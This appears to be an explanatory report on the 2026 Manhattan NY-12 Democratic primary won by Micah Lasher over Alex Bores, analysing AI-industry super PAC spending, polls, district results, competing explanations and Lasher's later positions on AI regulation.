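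Lasher also relied heavily on outside money. City & State New York reported that by the night of the debate, outside groups had spent more than $7.5 million to support him and $6.3 million to support Bores. Lasher's outside money came mostly from a former mayor with no single industry to defend, while Bores's came from people with a direct interest in the laws he wanted to write.

Bores's reply about OpenAI also had a weakness. Leading the Future clearly wanted Bores to lose, but Lasher had supported the same AI law, so OpenAI's executives probably were not eager to see Lasher in Congress either.

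Schwalbe joined the other four on June 9 for a second debate, which NY1 hosted with WNYC and Gothamist at Baruch College. The Associated Press reported that Bores's opponents used the debates to portray him as a pawn in a corporate feud. Schlossberg told him that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic," and that this had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's donors.

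Bores said in a statement to the Associated Press that the race had begun with AI donors trying to stop him, and that everyone who wanted AI regulation, including teachers and tech workers, had then rallied to him. He described the fight as "one ideology versus another" rather than a contest between two companies. Carson likewise described the two sides as "philosophical movements" that both had wealthy supporters.

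Both descriptions are partly true. The groups disagreed about whether states should regulate AI, and Public First had other donors before Anthropic's gift. But voters who saw the ads might have mainly noticed that rich people from rival companies were paying for them. City & State New York said the attacks could also hurt Lasher and Schlossberg by making Bores look like the candidate to beat.

### What the polls showed

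At least 11 polls of the primary became public between February and June. Most came from pollsters who work for Democrats, and several had a sponsor with a stake in the race. The candidates' figures are percentages of likely voters, and the sponsor column is blank where the pollster's client is unclear.

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Sponsor | Sample | Lasher | Bores | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
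|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | Probably Leading the Future | 300 | 8 | 9 | 23 | 16 | 33 |
| Feb. 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman | Leading the Future | 300 | 6 | 11 | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| Feb. 26–27 | Public Policy Polling | Public First Action | 608 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 13 | 30 |
| Feb. 25–March 2 | GQR | Conway's campaign | 500 | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 | 33 |
| March 9–13 | Hart Research | | 404 | 14 | 19 | 22 | 10 | 31 |
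| April 16–22 | Honan Strategy Group | | 300 | 28 | 19 | 20 | 9 | 23 |
| May 6–9 | Hart Research | | 400 | 20 | 21 | 17 | 10 | 28 |
| May 12–14 | GQR | | 500 | 23 | 26 | 14 | 17 | |
| May 11–15 | Tavern Research | | 910 | 16 | 20 | 17 | 9 | 28 |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College | PIX11 | 425 | 22 | 20 | 11 | 10 | 32 |
| Released June 11 | Siena | AARP New York | 416, all 50 or older | 32 | 21 | 9 | 13 | 21 |

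Late-February polls differed so much that both AI groups could claim success. Public First Action's poll put Bores narrowly ahead with 20 percent, while Leading the Future's put him at 11 percent, 12 points behind Schlossberg. Carson told Transformer that his opponents had spent nearly $2 million to smear Bores "and the result is that he's leading the primary." Conway's poll was closer to Leading the Future's. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* noted that prediction markets already had Lasher well ahead, though no poll did.

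Groups tend to publish the polls that suit them, so comparing one sponsor's poll with another's gives little evidence of whether support has shifted. Comparing surveys by the same pollster is safer. Hart Research and GQR each polled the race around early March and again in May.

Schlossberg fell from 22 to 17 percent in Hart's polls and from 25 to 14 percent in GQR's. Honan still had him at 20 percent in the second half of April, and Emerson had him at 11 percent by the middle of May, so most of the drop probably came in late April and the first half of May.

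Bores's rise is less certain. GQR's polls showed him climbing from 11 to 26 percent, the largest gain of any candidate, though part of that may be because fewer voters were undecided in the second poll. In Hart's polls he gained only two points, from 19 to 21. The other surveys of voters of all ages outside the Leading the Future and GQR series, from late February to mid-May, had him at 19 or 20. Bores may have surged in the spring, or he may have had about a fifth of the vote all along while Schlossberg fell to his level.

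Lasher's rise is better established. He gained six points in Hart's polls and 12 in GQR's. By April he was ahead in Honan's with 28 percent, although the sample was small and that figure looks high beside the May polls. He climbed after Bloomberg's super PAC had begun to advertise for him and Nadler had endorsed him.

By May the race between Lasher and Bores was close, with Emerson College Polling showing Lasher two points ahead, within the 4.8-point margin of error. Men preferred Bores by 27 percent to 19, and women preferred Lasher by 24 to 15. Conway's support came mostly from voters aged 60 and over, 18 percent of whom chose him. The figures for these groups are less reliable than the overall result because they come from smaller samples.

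Lasher's best news was AARP's June poll, in which he led Bores by 11 points among voters aged 50 and over, though a fifth of them were undecided. AARP expected that age group to cast up to three quarters of the ballots. The poll did not include younger voters, so his lead in the whole electorate could have been much smaller.

Emerson's poll appears to have been the last public one of voters of all ages. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent at least $12 million of its $15 million on Bores after that, and Think Big spent about half of its money in the final three weeks. No public poll measured how the full electorate responded to the heaviest advertising of the race.

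## The certified vote by assembly district

The Associated Press called the race for Lasher shortly after 10 p.m. on June 23, about an hour after the polls closed. The first returns were close enough to suggest a long night, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026), but Lasher soon pulled away. He led Bores 39 percent to 35 percent with 85 percent of the vote counted, the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported. Bores would have had to win the remaining ballots by more than 20 points to catch up.

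By 10:13 Bores was conceding at the Freehand Hotel on Lexington Avenue. He congratulated Lasher, and when someone started to boo, he laughed and cut it off. He told his supporters that Lasher was a dedicated public servant who would represent the district well.

### The certified count

A later count, with 94.21 percent of the city's ballot scanners reporting, put Lasher at 39.04 percent and Bores at 35.01, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). The Board of Elections attested the final result on July 14:

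| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Laura Dunn | 1,477 | 1.4% |
| Patrick Timmins | 330 | 0.3% |
| Christopher Diep | 214 | 0.2% |
| Total, including 166 other votes | 107,890 | 100% |

The 166 other votes were presumably write-ins. Lasher won by 4,303 votes, or 4.0 percentage points, so Bores would have won if about 2,150 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead.

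The ballots officials added after election night hardly changed the result. None of the top five candidates' shares moved by more than 0.2 percentage points, and Lasher's lead over Bores shrank by only a few hundredths of a point. The late ballots included mail ballots, votes from the last scanners to report, and affidavit ballots, which people cast when their names are missing from the voter list and officials must check their eligibility. The change therefore doesn't show how mail voters differed from everyone else. Late ballots also made little difference in Lasher's 2024 Assembly primary. His lead grew from 2,456 votes in the early count reported in the Columbia Spectator's *Micah Lasher Wins Primary for State Assembly District 69* to 2,571 in the final count.

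Schwalbe finished 1,231 votes ahead of Conway, although she raised about an eighth as much money. Emerson's mid-May poll had Conway at 10 percent, and he ended up with 6. Schlossberg got almost exactly the 11 percent he had in the poll. Lasher finished 17 points above his share in the poll and Bores 15 above his, which suggests the many undecided voters split fairly evenly between them.

Lasher won the nomination for a safe seat with votes from about 5 percent of the district's 772,000 residents. Many of the others were ineligible because they were children, noncitizens or not enrolled as Democrats, but many eligible Democrats also did not vote. AARP had counted nearly 94,000 Democrats aged 65 and over in the district, and Democrats of all ages cast only about 14,000 more votes than that.

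### Lasher's lead on the West Side

Eight Assembly districts contributed votes to the primary. Assembly and congressional boundaries don't match, so some of the eight lie only partly inside NY-12. Lasher led in two, both on the West Side, and Bores led in the other six:

| Assembly district | Main neighborhoods in NY-12 | Leader | Lead in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67th | Upper West Side | Lasher | 3,495 |
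| 69th | Northern Upper West Side and Morningside Heights | Lasher | 2,798 |
| The 73rd and five others | Mostly the East Side, Midtown and Chelsea | Bores | 1,990 combined |
| All of NY-12 | | Lasher | 4,303 |

Lasher took about 46 percent of the vote in his two West Side districts and 34 percent in the other six. Since he won 38.9 percent overall, around 40 percent of all votes, or roughly 44,000, must have come from those two districts. On that split, Bores took about 32 percent in the two West Side districts and 37 percent in the other six.

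Lasher won the West Side, his part of the district, by about 14 points and lost the larger remainder, six assembly districts, by about three. Bores would have needed to win those six by about 10 points to make up for the West Side. Lasher's support was far from purely local, since roughly half of his votes came from those six districts, but his whole margin came from the West Side.

Lasher won the 69th, which he represented in the Assembly, by more votes than Bores's combined lead of 1,990 in the six districts Bores carried. One of those six was the 73rd, Bores's own district on the Upper East Side. His lead there was under 1,990 votes, at least 800 fewer than Lasher's lead in the 69th. If it was close to 1,990, he and Lasher were nearly tied across the other five.

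These leads are in votes, not percentages, so they also depend on how many people voted in each district. A candidate can have a bigger lead in a district with high turnout, or in one entirely within NY-12, without being more popular there.

Lasher's largest lead was in the 67th Assembly District, which Linda Rosenthal represents, rather than in his own district, the 69th. One reason may be that some of the people he represented in Albany probably couldn't vote for him for Congress. West Side Spirit puts the northern edge of NY-12 at roughly 110th Street, and the 69th continues north of that into Morningside Heights. His margin over Bores in the 69th was still slightly larger, in votes, than his margin over Eli Northrup there in 2024, when the whole Assembly district could vote.

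The West Side's candidate won, as in 2022, when Nadler beat Maloney. But neither side of Central Park voted as a bloc. Lasher won less than half of the vote in his two best assembly districts and about a third in the rest of NY-12.

### Why the map cannot show how groups voted

A neighborhood's vote totals do not show how a particular group of its residents voted. The Upper West Side has many Jewish voters, for example, but Lasher's lead there does not show how they divided.

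If 30 percent of the voters in the 67th and 69th were Jewish, Lasher's 46 percent could have come from every Jewish voter and 23 percent of everyone else, from no Jewish voters and 66 percent of everyone else, or from anything in between. The two extremes are very unlikely, but they fit the totals. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of inferring how individuals behave from figures for a whole area.

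New York also counts votes by election district, which usually covers only a few blocks, and these results can narrow the range. If 90 percent of the voters in an election district belonged to a particular group and Lasher won 60 percent there, between 56 and 67 percent of the group must have voted for him. But people who live almost entirely among members of their own group may vote differently from those in mixed areas, so the result might not apply to the rest of the group.

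Lasher did best in areas where he had lived and held office, where Nadler had been on the ballot for decades, and where local Democratic officials had endorsed Lasher early. Any of these could explain his high vote there, whatever the voters' religion, age or income.

Polls are better evidence about groups because they survey individuals, though they have their own errors. AARP's June poll had Lasher 11 points ahead among voters aged 50 and over. If that lead had held and those voters had cast three quarters of the ballots, the most AARP expected, Bores would have had to win younger voters by about 17 points to lose by only four. That is plausible, but the age gap could have been much smaller if undecided older voters moved toward Bores in the last two weeks of the campaign.

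## Explanations of the result

Commentators and people involved in the race disagreed about why Lasher won by four points. Some credited the attack ads against Bores, while others thought the ads had helped Bores. Others pointed to Lasher's supporters and West Side base, voters' lack of interest in AI, or distrust of the money behind Bores. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and in a race that close, even a small effect could have decided the outcome.

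### The attack ads

Leading the Future spent about $8 million trying to defeat Bores, and he lost. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* described the result as one of the network's first victories in a competitive election.

The network's Josh Vlasto had expected the ads about Palantir's work for ICE to succeed. "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue," he said in the magazine feature *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). ICE raids were leading the news when the ads came out.

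There is good evidence that the attacks reached voters. Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026) covers 608 likely primary voters surveyed in late February, after Think Big had spent nearly $2 million. Fifty-five percent had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about Bores. Of those asked what they had heard (apparently only people who had heard something), 56 percent said it was mostly negative and 9 percent mostly positive. Nineteen percent of all respondents had an unfavorable opinion of Bores, compared with 9 percent for Lasher.

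It is less clear that the attacks changed many minds. Among both voters aged 18 to 45 and voters over 65, 58 percent had heard mostly negative things about Bores. But the younger group liked him by 40 percent to 10, while the older group disliked him by 26 percent to 15. Older voters may have found the ads more convincing or liked him less from the start. Schlossberg and Conway had higher unfavorable ratings than Bores, although Think Big was not advertising against them.

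Bores does not seem to have lost support among older voters after that. He had about 15 percent of voters over 45 in the February poll and 21 percent of those aged 50 and over in AARP's survey about three months later. Lasher rose from about 18 percent to 32 percent. The two polls used different methods and age ranges, so these changes are only approximate. They suggest Lasher pulled ahead among older voters by gaining support faster than Bores, though the ads may have helped slow Bores's gains.

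### Did the ads make Bores a contender?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which advocates for AI regulation, thinks the ads backfired. He told Axios that Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat."

Calvin is right about the final margin, which was 4,303 votes, but the public polls do not support his claim about the starting point. Leading the Future named Bores as its target in November 2025, and its ads began in December. The earliest public poll, conducted by Schoen Cooperman from February 4 to 9, put Bores at 9 percent, but the ads had been running for about two months by then.

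That poll also had only 300 respondents and a margin of error of 5.7 points, so Bores's support could have been from about 3 to 15 percent. West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* reports that Schoen Cooperman conducted a later February poll for Leading the Future, so Bores's opponents may well have paid for the first one too. Calvin could have relied on a private poll from the fall.

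Even if Bores did start in single digits, that would not show that the ads lifted him. Lasher had 8 percent in the same Schoen Cooperman poll, one point less than Bores, and he finished with 38.9 percent even though Leading the Future never targeted him. Candidates for an open seat often start low because few voters know them. City & State likewise wrote that Conway's poll, which had Bores at 11 percent in late February and early March, probably measured name recognition more than anything else.

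Calvin has a stronger case that the fight made Bores famous. Fortune (2026) wrote in early June that the spending seemed to have elevated Bores's campaign rather than damaged it. During one break in the June 4 debate, three of the five commercials were about him. In the first, Think Big called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The other two supported him, and one presented the attacks as a reason to vote for him, with a robotic voice playing an AI super PAC that Trump's donors had built to destroy him.

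The attacks also drew money to Bores's side, including Chris Larsen's, and that side eventually spent far more than Think Big. The ads could therefore have lost Bores votes among people who saw them but still helped him overall through the donations and news coverage they provoked. Elena Moore of NPR concluded that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt his chances of winning.

### Lasher's supporters and home ground

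The explanation with the most evidence is that Lasher had powerful supporters and a strong local base. Jewish Insider emphasized his experience and his support from Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg. Rogelberg wrote that observers had expected Lasher to beat Bores. Lasher was already well ahead in prediction markets in early March, according to Transformer. By then Nadler had endorsed him but Bloomberg and Hochul had not, and the AI groups had spent less than a tenth of their eventual total.

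Lasher also had more room to gain support than his rivals. In the February poll by Public Policy Polling, two thirds of voters had no opinion of him, the highest share for any of the four main candidates. Bloomberg's super PAC then spent millions of dollars introducing him to voters. Hochul was a useful ally too, since 65 percent of respondents approved of her work as governor, including 74 percent of those over 65.

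The timing fits this explanation but does not show which supporter mattered most. Bloomberg's ads and Hochul's endorsement both came during Lasher's spring rise in the polls, when Nadler was also campaigning for him.

Endorsements alone were not enough. Jewish Insider (2026) observed in May that Lasher's institutional support "hasn't automatically led into widespread party support." Bores also had institutional support, including from the state AFL-CIO, the municipal union District Council 37 and both teachers' unions that had endorsed Lasher for the Assembly in 2024.

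Local loyalty also explains only part of the result. Lasher's margin came from the West Side, but he also won many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected Bores to carry. Lasher's West Side roots do not explain his support there, which more likely came from Bloomberg's ads and Lasher's appeal to older voters. Bores did best in younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

### How much voters cared about AI

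Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that he was not convinced AI was "a top priority for voters." Rogelberg cited a ranking by David Shor's polling firm, Blue Rose Research, in which AI came 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue.

The ranking comes from Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck based on national surveys of online panels. The slide with the ranking gives no sample size, dates or question wording, so readers can't tell how the firm measured importance or how much the 29th-place issue differed from the 20th. Rogelberg put the sample at more than 6,000, and the other slides list surveys of 2,716 to 8,559 people. The slides don't report separate results for Manhattan Democrats.

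An issue can rank low in polls and still affect votes. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* noted that AI ranked above guns, climate change and abortion in Blue Rose Research's polling, and politicians would be unwise to ignore any of those. The firm also tested more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. However, those experiments measured support for the party, and Lasher and Bores were both Democrats.

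The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objected to the whole report, calling it a Democratic messaging document and pointing to its last slide, which covers the messages that help Democrats. The objection is a reasonable warning about the message tests but is weaker against the ranking, because a firm that wanted Democrats to campaign on AI would have had little reason to exaggerate how low the issue ranked.

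In the best local survey, AARP (2026) gave 416 likely primary voters aged 50 and over a list of 11 issues and asked which mattered most to their vote. Forty-nine percent chose threats to democracy, followed by prices and the cost of living with 9 percent and jobs and the economy with 8. The survey had no questions about AI, so it cannot show how many people would have chosen it. But only 3 percent failed to pick an issue, so few of these voters can have felt that the list left out the issue they cared about most.

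The concern about democracy suited Lasher, who had a detailed plan for confronting Trump. It should have suited Conway even better, since he focused his campaign almost entirely on it, yet he finished fifth.

AI could also have mattered to voters without helping either leading candidate much. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so a Democrat who wanted AI regulation could vote for him in good conscience. The race would have been a much better test of voter sentiment on AI if Bores's main opponent had opposed regulating it, though NOTUS had called the race one of the purest such tests that year.

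### The money behind Bores

Bores's wealthy supporters may also have lost him votes. Lasher and Schlossberg evidently thought they could, since both tied him to Anthropic in the debates. Think Big made a similar charge in its "bought and sold" ad, though technology investors and executives had paid for it. According to The Information, Lasher and Bores both criticized AI money in their election-night speeches, so each presumably thought the complaint was popular.

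No public poll appears to have tested whether the support from Public First or Anthropic's employees made voters less likely to back Bores. The closest evidence is that undecided voters split fairly evenly between Bores and Lasher in the weeks after Emerson's mid-May poll, when Jobs and Democracy PAC spent most of its money and Bores's rivals attacked him over that spending.

Any backlash was not strong enough to stop Bores from winning a large share of late deciders, but he did not gain on Lasher, despite the super PAC's heavy spending in the final weeks. Distrust of the donors may have offset some of the benefit of their ads, or voters may have seen so many ads about Bores by June that more made little difference.

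### The city's other primaries

Candidates with Lasher's kind of support did badly elsewhere in the city that night. Mayor Mamdani had endorsed in three House primaries, and all three of his candidates won, as Michigan Public's *Mamdani's political gamble pays off as his endorsed candidates sweep their primaries* (2026) reported:

| District | Mamdani's candidate | Main opponent | Opponent's prominent supporter | Result |
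|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | Claire Valdez | Antonio Reynoso | Rep. Nydia Velázquez, who was retiring | Valdez, 56.2% to 35.6% |
| 10th | Brad Lander | Rep. Dan Goldman | House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries | Lander, 66.0% to 33.8% |
| 13th | Darializa Avila Chevalier | Rep. Adriano Espaillat | Jeffries | Avila Chevalier, narrowly |

The 7th district is the closest comparison with NY-12, because in both a long-serving member was retiring and had endorsed a successor. The candidate Velázquez endorsed in the 7th lost by more than 20 points, so a popular incumbent's endorsement did not guarantee a win in 2026.

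The biggest difference was that Mamdani stayed out of NY-12, where none of the leading contenders ran as a candidate of the left. Emerson College Polling also found that his approval among likely Democratic voters was lower there than in the 7th and 10th districts. Lasher and Bores largely agreed about Israel, which Moore named as one of the deciding factors in the 10th and 13th districts.

In the February poll by Public Policy Polling, Lasher had 22 percent among people who voted for Mamdani in 2025 and 16 percent among Cuomo voters. The gap is small for groups of that size, but it gives no sign that Lasher depended on the mayor's opponents, so his win should not be read as a rejection of Mamdani. In the other primaries, candidates backed by party leaders often lost to candidates Mamdani had endorsed. Bores had no such endorsement, so those results are weak evidence of how much party leaders'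 support helped Lasher against him.

### How the AI groups reacted

Leading the Future did not mention Bores in its election-night statement after his defeat and instead stressed its support for "strong and smart guardrails" on AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on the scale of the one against Bores.

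Calvin told Axios that the group had not celebrated because "they know they were not responsible for it." That is possible, but the group could also have kept quiet because Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law, and because boasting about beating Bores would have drawn more attention to an unpopular industry's spending.

Brad Carson of Public First called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" for supporters of AI safety. He told Politico that his side had shown it could raise serious money, and he said its pressure had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. He also said he would welcome another such fight because this one had raised the profile of AI safety. Kovacevich dismissed this as spin, saying "You only need to spin when you don't succeed."

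Carson had already made this argument the day before the primary, when he told NOTUS that even a very narrow defeat would prove there was political support for AI regulation. He also advised people not to read too much into the result, because other issues could affect it. That caution applies to his own claim too, because the 34.9 percent who voted for Bores included people who liked his record on other subjects, lived on the East Side or preferred him to Lasher for some other reason.

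Bores, like Carson, claimed that his opponents' plan had failed. "They learned just how ready people are to push back," he said in his statement, which Moore quoted. In his concession speech, he insisted that he had not entered the race "to make a point about AI."

Kovacevich thought neither side had got what it wanted. Leading the Future had kept Bores out of Congress, but the seat was going to another supporter of AI regulation. He told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion," but could not. His trade group represents technology companies, so he is not neutral, but the facts support him on this point.

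Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores rather than opposed him, since Lasher's support for a data center moratorium could do the AI industry more harm, Politico reported.

### Why one race cannot settle the question

Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, called the AI groups' spending "a real experiment" in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). The experiment had no control group, because nobody can observe the same primary without the ads against Bores, or with those ads but without the money that came in to defend him.

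If the attacks cost Bores five points and the ads supporting him won him five, the result would have been the same as if neither had any effect, or if each had shifted the vote by ten points. The vote totals show only the combined effect of both campaigns, Bloomberg's ads, the endorsements and everything else.

The timing makes the problem worse, because both AI groups spent most heavily in the last few weeks, after the final public poll of the whole electorate. Public First was also partly responding to Leading the Future's spending, so voters saw more of both as the campaign went on. Together the two sides spent about $250 for every ballot cast, and probably few voters saw only one side's message. A group could learn more by mailing an ad to randomly chosen voters, then polling them and a similar group that had not received it.

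Some of the explanations are compatible. Lasher's supporters and local base could have given him an advantage regardless of the ads. The attacks on Bores's work at Palantir and on his donors could both have hurt him. AI could have been a minor issue for most voters and still have influenced enough votes to affect a four-point race. But Calvin and those who credit Leading the Future with beating Bores disagree about whether he would have done better if the group had left him alone, and they cannot both be right.

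The groups' records in other races do not settle that dispute, because they do not show how the same candidates would have done without the money. By the time of a CNBC report after the primary, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and one had lost, but Kovacevich pointed out that AI groups mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had supported lost in November.

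## From nominee to representative-elect, June to December 2026

Lasher gave his victory speech to a standing-room-only crowd at Jacob's Pickles, a restaurant on the Upper West Side. According to City & State, he said he had entered the race mainly to "revamp and recharge" the Democratic Party in Washington and to help make it an opposition party that could take on "the madman in the White House."

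He also addressed the two big AI companies that had taken "such an unusual interest" in the seat. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," he said, when it came to protecting "our kids, our jobs, our environment." West Side Spirit and Fortune (2026) both quote the line.

With that line, he committed to staying independent of the companies but not to any policy. Bills on chatbots, layoffs and data centers address AI's effects on children, jobs and the environment, but he isn't reported to have named one. He also simplified who had paid for the ads, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was a listed donor to the super PACs that bought them.

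### Did he adopt Bores's agenda?

Three days after the primary, Rogelberg wrote that Lasher had pledged to pursue "the same AI regulation agenda as the man he beat." Rogelberg does not quote the pledge or say where Lasher made it. City & State, West Side Spirit, and Campbell and Wuthmann covered the speech but mention no such promise. Campbell and Wuthmann quote him only on showing that Democrats have "bold new ideas" to help struggling Americans.

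Rogelberg's sentence probably loosely summarizes both men's support for AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so he and Bores agreed on safety rules for the most capable models. But Bores had a 43-point federal plan and Lasher had none, and they disagreed about data centers. Without a quotation, there is no good reason to treat Bores's proposals for independent safety tests or an AI dividend as Lasher's promises.

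Lasher told Straus News, the publisher of West Side Spirit, that night that Democrats needed a "battle plan" for a House majority, particularly on oversight, and a legislative agenda that people could believe in. Republicans still held both chambers of Congress, and the forecaster VoteHub gave Democrats a 71 percent chance of winning the House.

### The general election

Lasher's Republican opponent was Caroline Shinkle, an attorney from Midtown. Her campaign had about $74,000 on hand around the time of the primary, according to Campbell and Wuthmann, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the district by more than six to one.

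Lasher won on November 3, Campbell (2026) reported that night in *Mamdani allies Valdez, Avila Chevalier win House seats for New York*. He took about 77 percent of the vote to Shinkle's 20 and led by at least 143,402 votes. Those figures imply that roughly 250,000 people voted in the race, more than twice as many as in the primary.

Lasher did slightly worse than Nadler, who had won his last race by 80 percent to 19. The difference is too small to support a strong conclusion about Lasher, and Nadler had been on the ballot for decades.

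Democrats won 20 of New York's 26 House seats, a gain of one (Warren, 2026, *New York's House delegation will include 20 Democrats and six Republicans*). Lasher's new colleagues include Brad Lander, Claire Valdez and Darializa Avila Chevalier, the three candidates Mamdani endorsed in their primaries. Eli Northrup, whom Lasher beat in the 2024 Assembly primary, will succeed him in Albany.

### Little on AI after the primary

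On September 28, City & State published Lasher's tribute to Nadler, *Jerry Nadler set an example for all studious Manhattan politicians* (2026). The publication described Lasher as Nadler's "successor in Congress" five weeks before the general election.

No statement by Lasher on federal AI law, preemption, data centers, chatbots or AI-related job losses has turned up from July to early December. He may have discussed them at local events or in interviews that got little attention. He had no serious opponent to press him on AI, but other politicians were talking about it a great deal. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) described a new urgency among some members of Congress in mid-September, after grim warnings from industry leaders.

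Scott Wiener, another incoming Democrat, has been much more outspoken. As a state senator from San Francisco, he wrote SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed. In December he called for "very strong action" on AI in the new Congress (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). Members looking for a newcomer to lead on the issue will probably turn to Wiener before Lasher.

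Lasher's record and campaign promises leave a good deal open:

| Subject | What Lasher has said or done | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of advanced models | Co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported its stronger version | Which federal safety rules he would vote for |
| State AI laws | Co-sponsored several in New York | Whether Congress should override any of them |
| Data centers | Supported a moratorium | Whether he wants a national one, and what should end it |
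| Children | Said he would not take his cues from the AI companies | Which federal rules for chatbots he wants |
| Jobs | Proposed a guaranteed first job for young adults | Whether he supports a tax on AI companies or required reports on layoffs |
| Campaign money | Promised to keep refusing corporate PAC money | Whether he would object if an AI-linked super PAC supported him |

Lasher also does not appear to have said publicly which committee seats he wants. Committees usually rewrite a bill before the full House votes on it, so a new member's assignments largely determine which laws he can shape. Lasher's interest in investigations would suit the Judiciary Committee, where Nadler made his name, or the Oversight Committee.

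Two other committees, Science and Energy and Commerce, are likely to matter more for AI. When House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up a party commission on AI, he made the senior Democrats on both committees co-chairs by virtue of their posts, according to Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office (2025). The commission invited every House Democrat to take part and was due to meet throughout 2026. If it continues, Lasher could work on AI there without a seat on either committee.

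There is no public sign that Lasher has worked with Bores on federal policy since the primary, or met with Leading the Future or Public First. He and Bores both stayed in the Assembly for the rest of the year, so they may well have talked.

### A Democratic Congress and Trump's veto

Lasher will take office on January 3, 2027, with Democrats in control of both the House and the Senate. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that House Democrats voted 251 to 11 in November to nominate Jeffries for speaker.

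Jeffries had called in September for "decisive congressional action immediately" on AI, NPR reported. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker at the time, wanted the leading AI companies to regulate themselves. After the election, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

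Lasher has not promised any of this, and a majority may not be enough to pass it. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected stiff opposition from the Trump administration, which prefers a hands-off approach. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats will need either his signature or many Republican votes. Adam Kovacevich, the head of a tech trade group, had suggested to Rogelberg in June that a Democratic Congress would probably work on a bipartisan law. That would mean accepting some things Republicans want, most likely a limit on state laws.

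The House can call executives to testify and subpoena documents without Trump's approval. In his campaign platform, Micah Lasher promised "the most aggressive oversight hearings in U.S. history," but the targets he listed were ICE, tariffs, corruption, vaccines and the Justice Department, not AI companies.

Some Democrats may prefer hearings to legislation. According to Mesa, an AI program built by a Jeffries staffer wrote a memo in September recommending "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill." Jeffries' office said it had not known about the program and never used its material, so the memo is poor evidence of Jeffries' plans.

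### One national rulebook

A vote on preemption could force Lasher to choose between a federal AI law and state laws he helped pass. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which overrides them. If Congress set a ceiling, New York might be unable to enforce parts of the RAISE Act. The same could happen to the state's bills on chatbots and data centers, which Gonzalez was still urging Hochul to sign in October.

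Several proposals for national AI legislation appeared in 2026:

- The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set out recommendations to Congress in March, beginning with the protection of children.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Senator Blackburn's office's *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* makes the case for it largely through harm to children from social media and chatbots.
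- A Republican and a Democrat in Congress released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before anyone introduces it as a bill.
- Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September, according to CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* (2026).

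These bills expire when the current Congress ends, so Lasher will be able to vote on them only if sponsors introduce them again. The Stop Rogue AI Act will also need a new Republican sponsor, since Lawler lost his seat in November.

The discussion draft may be the best guide to a possible compromise. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the draft's two sponsors, took it as given that the country would govern AI and asked whether Congress would build a clear national framework. That week, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review, and the sponsors argued that because the review was voluntary, legislation was needed. Trahan explained the draft in an interview with Tech Policy Press (2026), whose host treated it as another of her "big swings" at a comprehensive law.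 Lasher therefore can't assume that his party will oppose a single national framework.

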